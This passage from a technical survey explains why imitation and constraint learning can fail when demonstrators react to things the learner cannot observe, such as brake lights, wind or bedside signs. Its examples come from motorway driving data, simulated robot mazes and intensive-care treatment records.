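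Zhang and colleagues compared each learner's distribution of outcomes with the demonstrator's, using a distance that is zero for a perfect match. A learner that used only the front car's speed had a distance of 0.0018. A learner that used both variables had more information but imitated far worse, with a distance of 0.2937.

### What "possible" means

In the theorem, imitation is "possible" only if a single method of computing a policy from the recorded data matches the demonstrator in every model that fits the diagram, whatever the model's equations. If the method fails for even one set of equations, such as the three above, it does not meet this standard, and if every method fails for some set, imitation is "impossible". The theorem does not measure how badly a learner would do on a real road.

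The loss may be much smaller than in the worst case. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, generated 10,000 random models for each of several diagrams, including one in which imitation is provably impossible. In that diagram, a learner using everything it could observe differed from the demonstrator by only 0.19% on average, compared with about 0.05% from sampling error in diagrams that allow perfect imitation. Randomly chosen equations rarely depend as strongly on a single hidden variable as the brake-light equations do, but the equations describing a real hazard may well do so. A driver's response to a lit tail light can determine whether the car crashes, even if that light is off most of the time.

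Knowing the actual frequencies in the data can sometimes rescue imitation when the diagram alone offers no guarantee. Zhang and colleagues call this practical imitability. In one of their examples, an action X affects an intermediate result W, which in turn affects the outcome Y, and a hidden variable influences both X and Y. The equations are

X ← U₁ ⊕ U₂, W ← X ⊕ U₃, Y ← W ⊕ U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are each 1 with probability 0.9, and U₃ is 1 with probability 0.1. Substituting gives Y = U₁ ⊕ U₃, so the demonstrator succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Copying the demonstrator's frequencies means choosing X = 1 on 18% of occasions without knowing U₂, and this succeeds only about 70% of the time.

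A learner that always chooses X = 0 succeeds 82% of the time, the same as the demonstrator. The learner can discover this because the data in this example include W and Y. Nothing hidden affects both X and W, so it can estimate how the action changes W, and then how W changes Y by comparing cases in which the demonstrator took the same action. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities and summing the products gives the success rate of any policy, and the learner picks one that matches the demonstrator's 82%.

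If the data do not include the outcome, the learner needs another recorded variable through which the action's whole effect on the outcome passes. The original brake-light example has no such variable, and no policy based on Z can score more than 0.5 there, so knowing the frequencies does not help. Even when knowing them does help, the learner only matches the demonstrator's average. In the second example, the demonstrator fails when U₁ and U₃ are equal, while the learner fails when U₂ and U₃ are equal. Both fail 18% of the time, but on different occasions. This is a serious limitation when learning a prohibition, because a learner can match the demonstrator's accident rate while running into dangers that the demonstrator always avoided.

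### Car horns and sequences of decisions

A learner may not need the demonstrator's senses if it can get the same information another way. Kumor and colleagues imagine a human driver who looks ahead and listens for horns from cars behind and to the side, and a self-driving car that has cameras but no microphone. F, B and S describe the cars in front, behind and at the side, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The horn is H = F ⊕ B ⊕ S, and the driver chooses X = H, so the score, Y = ¬X ⊕ F ⊕ B ⊕ S, is always 1.

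With cameras on all sides, the self-driving car can compute F ⊕ B ⊕ S, so it also scores 1 every time without hearing a horn. If it has no side cameras, it cannot observe S, and every policy it could use scores 0.5. The car does not need a microphone as long as its cameras capture everything that would make somebody sound a horn.

The same might be true of tail lights. A driver often brakes because traffic further ahead has slowed, and the drone records that traffic. A learner with the whole 420-metre view might therefore predict the front car's braking before that car slows. But a self-driving car has no drone above it, so it could not use a policy that needs this view.

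The horn example involves one decision, but driving involves many, and each changes the situation for the next. An earlier version of the criterion for sequences tests each action in a diagram that still includes some of the demonstrator's influence on other actions. Kumor and colleagues show that this test can wrongly indicate that imitation will work. Their example uses two hidden coin tosses, U₁ and U₂. The demonstrator sets the first action X₁ to U₁, then observes Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂ and sets the second action X₂ to Z. The score, ¬(X₁ ⊕ X₂ ⊕ U₂), is then always 1 because the terms cancel. The learner has to guess the first action. It can copy the second exactly, but the score is then 1 only when the guess matches U₁, so its average falls to 0.5.

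Their own criterion works backwards from the last action, at each step using a diagram in which the learner already makes all the later decisions. For every action, either a set of observed variables must close the paths between the action and the outcome, as before, or the action must no longer affect the outcome because of what the learner does later. A wrong first action is harmless if later actions cancel its effects and the learner does not base them on information that the first mistake has distorted. Kumor and colleagues prove that a learner can match the demonstrator if and only if every action meets one of these conditions. They also give an efficient way to check this, though the designer still has to supply the diagram.

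### Speed limits and gaps on the same motorways

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) also used highD to test constraint learning, in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They divided the recordings into 3,041 short scenes. In each scene, a program drives one car while the others repeat their recorded movements. The car has to reach its destination without crashing, leaving the road or running out of time. One version adds a speed limit of 40 m/s (144 km/h), and another adds a minimum gap of 20 m to other vehicles. The learner has to infer the added rule from demonstrations.

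Liu and colleagues used a program to generate the demonstrations rather than taking them from the people in the recordings. Nobody knows exactly which constraints those people obeyed, so there would be no correct answer to compare with the learner's. The researchers gave the program the rule, trained it to earn as much reward as it could while obeying it, and recorded its successful runs. This makes the test easy to score, but it also removes the difference between what the demonstrator and the learner can perceive. Both drive in the same simulation, which has no tail lights for either to react to.

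The learner observes the variables that both rules concern. Its input has 76 features, including the speeds of nearby vehicles and the distances to them. Liu and colleagues withhold only which feature the rule depends on. Even so, the four methods they compared broke the gap rule in 19% to 41% of test runs, and the one with the lowest rate often drove off the road. The method with the highest rate extends the likelihood method that Scobee and Sastry applied to people walking around an obstacle.

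The thresholds also have little to do with safety. Liu and colleagues tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, which are closer to those in most countries, but many of the recorded cars were already going faster when their scenes began. They also tried gaps of 40 and 60 m, but even a program that was given the rule kept leaving the road to maintain such a gap. They settled on 20 m, which gives a driver about two thirds of a second at the recordings' average speed of about 30 m/s. The usual advice is to stay two seconds behind the car ahead, which would mean 60 m at that speed.

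Later researchers have reused the test. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports fewer violations and higher rewards than other methods under the same two rules. This is evidence that the new method is better at inferring a rule from recorded features, but the test doesn't measure how well it would work if the rule depended on something missing from the data.

Other benchmarks have the same limitation. In the 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues, two tables list twelve constraints for simulated robots and motorway driving:

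| What the constraint limits | Number of tests |
| --- | --- |
| A robot's position along one axis | 5 |
| A robot's speed | 2 |
| The angular velocity of a robot's leg | 2 |
| The angle of a robot's thigh | 1 |
| A car's speed | 1 |
| A car's distance from other vehicles | 1 |

The learner can observe all of these quantities or work them out from its observations. The survey also describes grid worlds in which the learner must find forbidden squares and knows the coordinates of every square. A method could pass all of these tests and still fail whenever the demonstrators were reacting to something the learner cannot observe.

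Liu and colleagues open their survey with a car joining a motorway, where the safe gap depends on the traffic and the weather. They warn that a fixed gap learned from old recordings could be too cautious or dangerously short, and they suggest models that track how constraints change over time. Such a model would still need some sign of the weather in its input. It could not learn how weather affects the safe gap from the highD recordings, because Krajewski and colleagues filmed only on sunny, windless days. A gap rule learned from these recordings would fit all of the data, and nothing in the data would suggest that it might be wrong in rain.

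### Learning from the real drivers

*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* learned a constraint from about 100 paths of human drivers in the highD dataset. The constraint had two variables, a car's speed and its distance from the car in front, measured centre to centre. The learned rule required 60 to 80 m at 20 m/s and 125 to 150 m at about 40 m/s, which is three to four seconds of travel at either speed. Constraints learned by two other methods required 160 to 180 m at the higher speed. Nobody knows the drivers' true constraint, so we can't tell which method came closest to it.

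Even if the learner infers the drivers' following gaps accurately, those gaps might be unsafe for a car that cannot see brake lights. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s and can brake equally hard. If the second car starts braking half a second later than it would if it could see brake lights, because it has to wait for the first to slow visibly, it uses up another 15 m of the gap. A gap that was adequate for the human drivers could therefore be too short for the learner, because the humans' safety depended partly on the early warning.

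Some newer experiments do hide the hazard. The robot with the pan of wax could hardly detect temperature with its colour camera, but it learned from labelled data rather than from an expert's avoidance. The modified highD tests by Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim also hide variables, but they measure whether a learner matches the demonstrator's results and don't require it to state a prohibition.

A small change to Liu and colleagues' motorway test would fill this gap. The simulation could switch on a tail light whenever the recorded acceleration showed the front car braking, and the rule could forbid accelerating towards a lit tail light. Only the demonstrating program, not the learner, would receive the light as input, and the scorer would count how often the learner broke the rule. To check whether other information can replace the light, the designers could run the test once with only the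 nearest cars in view and once with the traffic further ahead also in view.

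## A simulated robot in wind it cannot sense

A proxy is harmless as long as it keeps its usual relation to what it stands in for. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) measured what happens when that relation breaks. They trained simulated robots to cross mazes in a wind and then changed the wind.

In one version, an ant-like robot with eight joints has 1,000 steps to reach a goal. The expert, a trained program, knows which way its body is facing. The learner has a compass instead. Gusts of wind push the robot and deflect the compass. Neither the expert nor the learner can sense the wind.

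The expert cannot sense the wind, which is the hazard here, so its behaviour contains no warning about it. The variable that only the expert observes, its heading, is harmless in itself. The experiment therefore tests how a broken proxy affects a learner's skill, not whether the learner can infer a prohibition.

### Why the compass stops working

The expert's turns depend on its heading. If it faces east and the way to the goal is south, it turns right. The compass reading depends on the heading too, so it predicts the turns, and a learner that looks for anything that predicts the expert's actions will use it. But the reading also depends on the wind, and the learner learns the relation between readings and turns that held in the wind during the demonstrations. In a different wind, the same reading corresponds to a different heading, and the robot steers into a wall.

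In a causal diagram, the path runs turn ← heading → compass ← wind → success. Two arrows meet at the compass, as they did at the left car's braking in the modified motorway data. The path stays closed until the learner takes the compass into account, and doing so links its turns to the wind.

Tagor and colleagues also give a smaller example with exact numbers. A robot at a junction chooses between an exposed route, which always succeeds in calm weather and always fails in wind, and a sheltered route, which succeeds 75% of the time in any weather. The wind blows a quarter of the time during the demonstrations, so both routes succeed equally often. The expert has no reason to prefer either, so it takes whichever it is facing, which is the sheltered route two thirds of the time. The learner has a compass that shows the right route in calm weather and the wrong one in wind.

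When the compass indicates the sheltered route, the expert takes that route six times out of seven. When it indicates the exposed route, the expert takes that one three times out of five. A learner that always predicts the expert's likeliest action will therefore follow the compass. Tagor and colleagues then let the wind blow three quarters of the time:

| Who chooses the route | Success, wind 25% of the time | Success, wind 75% of the time |
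| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 75% | 58% |
| Learner that follows the compass | 69% | 40% |
| Learner that ignores the compass and copies how often the expert took each route | 75% | 58% |
| Learner that ignores the compass and always takes the expert's more common route | 75% | 75% |

The compass-follower does badly because the wind reverses its compass. When it is windy, it takes the exposed route two thirds of the time and fails every time.

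The last learner beats the expert only because the expert happened to face the sheltered route more often. If the expert had faced the exposed route two thirds of the time, this learner would have succeeded 25% of the time in the windier conditions, compared with 42% for the expert.

Some methods try to make imitation more robust by giving extra weight to situations that are rare in the demonstrations. Tagor and colleagues prove that this cannot help here. Following the compass is the best prediction of the expert's action for each individual reading, so changing the weights does not change the best prediction.

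### Choosing which readings to ignore

Tagor and colleagues decide what the learner may use by applying Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim's criterion for sequences of decisions. The compass influences nothing else in the diagram, so reading it gives the learner no control over the outcome, and using it opens a path to the wind. The method drops the compass and keeps the robot's position, joint angles and velocities.

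Applying the criterion to a whole run is slow because the diagram contains every variable at every step. The calculation took 7 seconds for a single step and more than four hours for 2,000 steps. The learner also has to consider more variables with each step. Tagor and colleagues therefore solve the problem for a short stretch of k + 1 steps and reuse the answer throughout the run, so the learner always receives the same kinds of variables from the last k steps.

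They prove that this sliding window gives a valid answer if no influence, including one that passes through hidden causes, reaches back more than k steps and the causal structure is the same at every step. They used a window of 10 steps for the ant. In the larger ant maze, windows of 1 to 10 steps worked well, but a window of 100 gave most methods more inputs than they could handle.

Even with a correct diagram, the maze does not meet the conditions for perfect imitation, because the hidden heading affects both the expert's actions and where the robot goes. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the remaining variables to carry enough information. For instance, the robot's recent positions show which way it has been moving.

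### Success rates in four mazes

Tagor and colleagues tested four imitation methods, each in an ordinary version that used every reading and a causal version that left out the misleading one. Direct copying predicts the expert's action from the current observations. GAIL trains a second network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and trains the learner to behave in ways that the network classifies as the expert's. In SQIL, the learner receives a reward of 1 for the expert's recorded steps and 0 for its own, and learns which actions lead to more reward later. IQ-Learn infers long-run values that would explain the expert's choices. The causal versions of SQIL and IQ-Learn are new, while those of direct copying and GAIL already existed.

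A second robot, a humanoid with 21 joints, had 2,000 steps to cross its mazes during earth tremors. Its learner could not observe the velocity of the robot's centre of mass and had a vibration sensor that the tremors disturbed. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal after the wind or tremors had changed:

| | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
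| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 87.6 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| Direct copying | 0 | 0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| GAIL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SQIL | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| IQ-Learn | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Causal direct copying | 77.9 | 39.8 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| Causal GAIL | 74.1 | 7.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal SQIL | 90.7 | 45.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| Causal IQ-Learn | 84.3 | 58.9 | 19.1 | 3.0 |

Tagor and colleagues report that the new methods reach 90% of the expert's success rate on average. Across the four mazes, the expert succeeded 46% of the time, causal SQIL 42% and causal IQ-Learn 41%. The 90% figure depends mostly on the ant mazes, where success was common. In individual mazes, the new methods' success rates ranged from 43% to 114% of the expert's. The results from the large humanoid maze are weak evidence either way, because the expert rarely reached the goal and each learner had only 100 test runs.

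The earlier causal methods also ignored the compass, but they performed poorly in longer mazes. In the large ant maze, causal direct copying followed the expert's path at first, but small errors took it into places no demonstration covered, and it could not get back. Causal GAIL learned to cross only about the first two thirds of that maze. The new methods practised in the simulator for up to two million steps, which taught them to recover from their own mistakes. This kind of practice is easy in a simulator but unsafe near a real hazard that the learner is supposed to avoid.

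When the wind behaved as it had in the demonstrations, the ordinary versions of GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn scored about as well as the causal ones, and sometimes better. Testing only in those conditions would not have revealed the problem with the compass or given an engineer a reason to leave it out.

The best evidence that the compass caused the failures comes from tests in which Tagor and colleagues varied how far its reading deviated from the true heading. At 15% of the full deflection, three of the four ordinary methods succeeded about 80% of the time in the medium ant maze, and ordinary GAIL did slightly better than causal GAIL. At 50%, ordinary SQIL and IQ-Learn never reached the goal. Even at 15%, the other three methods did better without the compass, although ignoring it discards real information. Removing it raised direct copying's success rate from 48% to 81%, while SQIL and IQ-Learn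 gained only a few percentage points.

The designer must know in advance that wind is present, that it disturbs the compass, and that the compass affects nothing else. An arrow missing from the diagram can lead the method to keep the wrong variables, and Tagor and colleagues leave open the problem of learning the diagram from data. In this maze, anyone who could draw the diagram could probably have removed the compass by hand. The method should be more useful when many recorded variables interact. The sliding window also excludes hazards with long-lasting effects, such as slowly drifting dynamics.

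### Using the past to filter out noise

The method of Shao and colleagues needs no diagram but makes stronger assumptions about the noise. Their distinction between variables hidden only from the learner and noise hidden from both also fits the maze, where the heading is of the first kind and the wind of the second. They write the recorded action at time t as

aₜ = π(sₜ, uₜ) + nₜ,

where π is the expert's policy, sₜ the recorded state, uₜ what only the expert observes, and nₜ noise that neither party observes and that averages zero. The learner should reproduce the first term and leave out the second. This is difficult because the noise also affects the state, so that states and noise are correlated in the data.

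In a simple example, an expert flies a drone along a straight line and steers back by half of any deviation. A gust pushes the drone sideways and adds the same amount to the recorded steering movement. If the gusts are unrelated to the drone's position beforehand and vary as much as that position did, they add 0.5 to the slope of a line fitted to steering against position. The learner therefore gets a slope of −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, as if the expert never corrected the drone's course.

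The learner can solve the problem by using the drone's position before the gust. Across all the occasions when the drone started 2 m to the right, the gusts average out, so the average position afterwards is still 2 m to the right, and the average recorded correction is 1 m to the left. The ratio of the average correction to the average position gives the expert's true rule, which is to correct half the displacement.

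Statisticians call the earlier position an instrument. An instrument is related to the learner's input but not to the noise, and it affects the action only through that input. Shao and colleagues use the recorded history up to k steps ago, where k is the number of steps after which the noise has lost any connection with its earlier values. They look for a policy f that satisfies

E[aₜ − f(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0,

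where hₜ is the history up to time t. In words, among cases with the same early history, the policy's average action must equal the average recorded action. Their program first learns what tends to follow each early history, and then fits a policy to these simulated continuations.

The history also tells the learner something about u. The best the learner can do is to average the expert's actions over the values of u that the history makes plausible. Shao and colleagues prove that the learner's total reward over T steps falls short of the expert's by at most

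T²(ceν + 2δ),

where c measures how sensitive behaviour is to errors under the noise, e is the error in fitting the policy, ν is larger for weaker instruments, and δ measures how much of u the history fails to reveal. More demonstrations can reduce e, but they cannot reduce δ.

In a simulation of the airline example, seasonal demand changed about every 30 steps. When the noise lasted one step, the full method came closest to the expert. A learner that used the history without filtering out the noise earned little more than one that set prices at random. A learner that filtered out the noise but ignored demand fell in between. When the noise lasted 20 steps, the full method lost nearly all its advantage over the learner that ignored demand, because 20-step-old records were of little use for estimating current demand.

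A hidden hazard leaves a usable trace if it outlasts the noise and affects something in the record before it does harm. Ice on a long road can leave one, because a car slows less than expected when the driver first touches the brakes. The wet strip in the station does not change a traveller's steps until the traveller sees it. Earlier travellers' detours reveal it, but only while people who can see the floor keep passing.

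Past actions can also mislead a learner once it acts alone. The actions in the demonstrations reflect what the expert saw, but the learner's past actions reflect only its own choices. Shao and colleagues describe a well-known case in which a learner that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the brake indicator is already on. This rule predicts the expert's braking well but is useless for deciding when to start braking.

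Shao and colleagues also assume that the noise is added to the action and fades within k steps, although the data generally cannot confirm the value of k. They warn that their method does not suit every setting, especially healthcare, where hidden influences typically combine in more complicated ways.

### Rules that depend on brakes and weather

The constraints a learner infers also reflect conditions that nobody recorded. Qadri and colleagues prove that such a learner recovers the set of states from which failure is inevitable, which control engineers call the backward reachable tube.

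They first prove that the best behaviour is the same whether the driver must avoid trees or this larger set. Entering the set leads to a crash, and the moment of impact is part of the set, so a driver who avoids trees also avoids the set, and vice versa.

Next, the learner compares the states an unconstrained agent would visit with those the expert visits. In the idealised case, both behave randomly enough to visit every state open to them. The expert then visits every state except those in the tube, and the learner marks exactly those as forbidden.

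To test this, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car that had to avoid a round obstacle on about 200 different journeys. One version of the car was agile, and the other had less than half as much control over its speed and steering. The region learned from the agile car nearly matched the obstacle, while the one learned from the sluggish car was clearly larger. Errors remained in places that few demonstrations reached. Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers could easily have missed the difference because they often used agile systems.

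The tube also depends on disturbances such as wind and friction. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop on a dry road, where it can brake at 8 m/s², but 50 m on a wet road, where it can brake at only 4 m/s². A learner that watches careful drivers on dry roads will infer that a car at this speed must stay at least 25 m from a barrier. On a wet road, that rule allows the car to be 35 m away at that speed, when a crash is already unavoidable.

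Qadri and colleagues analyse the transfer of a rule from one vehicle to another. A rule learned from a sluggish vehicle makes an agile one too cautious, just as the 50 m rule would on a dry road. A rule learned from a very agile vehicle forbids little more than the obstacle itself, and a less agile vehicle can use it safely if it plans ahead with an accurate model of its own dynamics. In the braking example, a learner that knows the road is wet will start to brake at least 50 m from the barrier even though the rule requires only 25 m, but a learner with no variable for wetness will not.

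Qadri and colleagues propose, for future work, learning a separate constraint under each of several dynamics and forbidding only the states that every one of these constraints forbids. If the dynamics vary enough, the states that remain forbidden should approximate the true failure set, which here is the barrier itself.

With only the two road conditions, the overlap is the 25 m rule. This suits a learner with information about its current braking ability. A learner that cannot distinguish wet roads from dry ones should avoid every state that any constraint forbids, so it should keep 50 m away. But it can learn the 50 m rule only if someone recorded which demonstrations took place on wet roads. In a mixed set, drivers on dry roads would show that 30 m is acceptable, just as one crossing on a dry day ruled out the ban on red mats.

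### Why even a small change can matter

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that even a small change in the dynamics can make a learned reward very wrong. Their result covers the three most common models of how demonstrators choose their actions. However small the change, some rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well will differ under the new dynamics by as much as their measure of difference allows.

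They illustrate this with a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it lands on the square directly to its right or on one of the two diagonal squares on that side, each with equal probability. Its other moves slip in the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these landings, and another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 when the robot tries to move right. If landings on the left have the opposite rewards and landings directly above or below earn nothing, the two functions have the same average for every move, so no demonstration on the slippery grid can distinguish them. On a grid that is not slippery, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

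The second function is contrived, and a learner that prefers simple explanations would probably choose the first. Skalse and Abate note that this preference can help when the true reward is also simple. Their theorems cover the worst case and do not show that transfer usually fails.

The theorems concern rewards, but a soft constraint has the same ambiguity because it limits only the average total cost. If two cost functions have the same average for every action on the slippery grid, they permit the same behaviour there but can permit different behaviour elsewhere.

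Skalse and Abate also show that these methods cannot guarantee a correct reward if the learner's model of the dynamics during the demonstrations is even slightly wrong. An unrecorded wind can cause such an error. They cite earlier research that reduced the ambiguity by combining information from several environments, much as Qadri and colleagues hope to do for constraints. This requires the learner to have information about how the environments differ. If they differ only in a wind that nobody recorded, the learner will treat them as the same environment.

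## Treatment records that omit what the doctor saw

A patient in intensive care has low blood pressure, which doctors usually treat first with intravenous fluid. The doctor listens to the chest and hears crackles, a sign that fluid may already be collecting in the lungs. More fluid could make breathing harder, so the doctor withholds it and starts a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The hospital database records the blood pressure, the laboratory results and the treatment, but not the crackles.

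Suppose a learner has the records of 100 patients with nearly identical readings. Doctors gave fluid to 80 of them and withheld it from the 20 who had crackles in their lungs, which the records omit. The learner may conclude that fluid is right for all of them and the doctors made 20 mistakes, or that most doctors favour fluid and a few avoid it. If the patients with crackles also tended to breathe fast, it may infer a rule against giving fluid at a high breathing rate. A learner following that rule would withhold fluid from people who breathe fast because of pain or fever, and would fail to detect the danger in a patient with crackles whose ventilator sets the breathing rate.

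*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that records can also be wrong about the treatment, because an entry may show what a doctor ordered rather than what the patient received. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about how the recorded and actual treatments differ, a learner can still work out how well a treatment policy would do. Crackles are a harder problem because the database has no entry for them at all.

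### The smallest adjustment that makes the doctors right

Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors' choices were close to the best possible, and ask how much unrecorded information it would take to make them look that way. Their method is minimum-perturbation inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, and the perturbation is an adjustment to that reward for one patient's stay.

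For stay n at time t, let x be the recorded state and a the treatment the doctor chose. The method gives each stay its own adjustment zₙ and looks for the smallest set of adjustments that explains the treatments:

minimise Σₙ ‖zₙ‖, subject to Σₙ,ₜ D(aₙₜ, π(zₙ, xₙₜ)) ≤ ζ.

Here π is the best policy under the adjusted reward, D measures how badly that policy predicts the doctor's choice, and ζ is the total mismatch allowed. If every adjustment is zero, this is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. An adjustment could also encode the full list of treatments in a stay, but that would match every choice without revealing why the doctor made it, so the method looks for much smaller adjustments.

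Finding the smallest adjustments requires a fixed scale for their size. If the reward for a treatment included a term φz, with the learner choosing both φ and z, the learner could halve every z and double φ without changing the reward, and so make the adjustments as small as it liked. Benac and colleagues prevent this by removing the multiplier φ. Each adjustment zₙ is a set of bumps in the reward, centred on particular combinations of recorded readings and fading with distance from them. The size of zₙ is the total height of its bumps, ignoring sign, and each bump counts once per stay, however many hours it affects.

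They also fit the model in two phases. In the first, the model learns one reward for all patients from the recorded data alone. In the second, they freeze that reward and let the model add bumps, with a penalty on their size. Another term keeps the model's predictions without bumps close to those of the first phase, so most of the improvement has to come from the bumps.

In their hospital example, doctors choose between Treatments A and B according to an unrecorded blood pressure. A calculation for this example shows what the size of the adjustment measures. Suppose each patient receives one treatment, and the model chooses it with probability proportional to exp(reward / 0.3). To match the overall rates of 25% for A and 75% for B, the first phase sets the reward for B higher than the reward for A by 0.3 × ln 3 = 0.33. To give every doctor's actual choice a probability of 95%, the model must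 set the reward for the chosen treatment higher than the other by 0.3 × ln 19 = 0.88. A patient who received B therefore needs an adjustment of 0.55, and one who received A needs 1.21. The average across patients is 0.72. Doubling the divisor to 0.6 would double these reward differences and adjustments, so Benac and colleagues keep it at 0.3 in every comparison.

### Three tests with information removed

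The simplest test is a navigation task. A simulated agent moves up to the middle of a square, then turns left or right depending on a hidden coin toss. The learner observes only the agent's position. Two longer versions add a second fork. In one, the same toss decides both turns, and in the other, each turn has its own toss.

The second test simulates 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy for a slow-growing brain tumour. The third uses real records of 1,684 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure, from a public database of a Boston hospital. Each hour, the doctors gave a vasopressor, fluid, both or neither. In both medical tests, Benac and colleagues hid some variables from the learner and measured how the adjustments changed.

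| Test | What the learner observed | Accuracy before adjustment | Accuracy after | Average size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation, one fork | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two forks, one coin toss | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two forks, two coin tosses | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | All but one tissue measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
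| Cancer | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All the chosen variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation accuracies cover only the areas where the paths diverge. Elsewhere, the learner was almost always right without any adjustment. Adding a second fork did not increase the size of the adjustment when the same coin toss decided both turns, but adding a second coin toss more than doubled it. The adjustments fell into two groups with one coin toss and four with two, although nobody had told the learner about the coins.

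In the cancer simulator, the size of the adjustments rose as Benac and colleagues hid more from the learner. When the learner saw only the time, it did worst around months 3, 9 and 22, and the method placed its large adjustments near those months. In a hospital, researchers could use this to decide which moments to ask the doctors about. The intensive-care results show that the size depends on which variables are missing, not just how many. Adding weakly predictive variables to the time barely changed the size, while adding the rest cut it by more than half.

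The accuracy after adjustment is weaker evidence. The intensive-care model has 30 possible bump positions and four treatment options, so it has 120 adjustable numbers for each stay. An average stay has only about 59 recorded steps. The penalty keeps many of those numbers near zero, but the model fits them to the same treatments it then "predicts". Benac and colleagues note that earlier methods matched only 50% to 60% of the actions on this task. Those results are more fairly compared with the 63% that their model achieved before any adjustment.

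### Hidden information or bad decisions?

Even with all the chosen variables, the intensive-care records required an average adjustment of 5.63. Some of this may reflect crackles and other bedside signs, and some may reflect measurements that the hospital had but the researchers left out, such as potassium. Some may also reflect doctors who were tired, inexperienced or following a local habit, because the method counts whatever adjustment is needed to make every decision look right.

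*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) argues that clinical practice often violates the assumption that doctors act near-optimally, because expertise, hospital protocols and patients all vary. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) gives an example in which two clinicians reject a computer's recommendation of the same drug, a novice because the drug is unfamiliar and an experienced internist because the patient's potassium is 5.6. If the learner's variables don't include potassium, the two decisions look identical, and both would increase the adjustment.

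A small adjustment can mislead too. The method responds when doctors act differently in similar recorded states. If every patient with crackles in the data also breathed fast, and no one else did, the first phase would attribute the withheld fluid to breathing rate, and the adjustment would be close to zero. Rare hazards are also easy to overlook in an average. If one stay in 100 needs an adjustment of 1.2 and the others need none, the average is 0.012.

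Benac and colleagues suggest that a small size justifies more confidence in using a dataset to train or evaluate a policy. That is reasonable if the worry is unexplained variation in the doctors' behaviour, but it offers no protection against a perfect proxy. Nor does the method recover the missing variable when the size is large. It can show that something distinguished two groups of patients and where in the recorded data they diverged, but someone who was at the bedside has to say what it was. (Some robots make a related estimate as they work, of how well their own variables explain a person's corrections.)

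### Several kinds of doctor

Demonstrations may also vary because the demonstrators obey different constraints. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, give the example of trucks and cars, which need different following distances. Their method takes a mixed, unlabeled set of demonstrations, estimates how often each type of demonstrator takes each action in each state, and assigns each demonstration to the type that fits it best. It then infers a separate constraint for each type, trains a policy to obey it, and repeats these steps. It classifies whole demonstrations rather than single actions because a truck and a car often do the same thing at a given moment.

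Qiao and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots, each in two types with opposite limits on its position. The learned policies never broke either limit with two of the robots, but they broke the limits in 25% to 55% of test runs with the other two, which was still better on average than the alternatives. The method also recovered after the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% of the demonstrations in the first round of training.

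In the hospital, such a learner might well put the stays with crackles in one group and the rest in another. The method of Benac and colleagues would have found the same split, but one method would attribute it to differences between doctors and the other to differences between patients. If the doctors differ, a hospital can choose the style it prefers and apply it to everyone, but if the patients differ, applying either style to everyone will harm some of them.

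Records that identify the doctor would help distinguish these explanations. If the same doctors give fluid to some patients and withhold it from others with the same readings, a fixed difference between doctors cannot fully explain the treatment choices. The crackles may also appear halfway through a stay, so that neither group fits the whole stay. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) handles such changes by dividing each record into shorter stretches and learning a policy for each group of similar stretches.

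Islam also treats some of the variation as error and gives better demonstrations more weight. In the tests with students, the weight depends on how much a student learned. If a hospital measured quality by survival, it would tend to give less weight to the doctors whose patients had crackles, because those patients were sicker before treatment.

The method of Shah and colleagues, which separates shared constraints from personal preferences, would not help here, because it would drop any rule against fluid as soon as one doctor gave fluid to a patient who had the same readings but clear lungs. A learner can also infer rules from experts' mistakes. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* predicts that, if the experts perform poorly, its method will find other constraints that make their behaviour look optimal.

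### Older methods for omitted variables

Statisticians have long asked how much an unrecorded variable could distort a comparison. Suppose fluid has no effect on survival, but patients with crackles are 30 percentage points less likely to survive. If 10% of patients who received fluid had crackles, compared with 50% of those who did not, the survival rate will be 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 12 percentage points higher among the treated patients. This false benefit is called omitted-variable bias.

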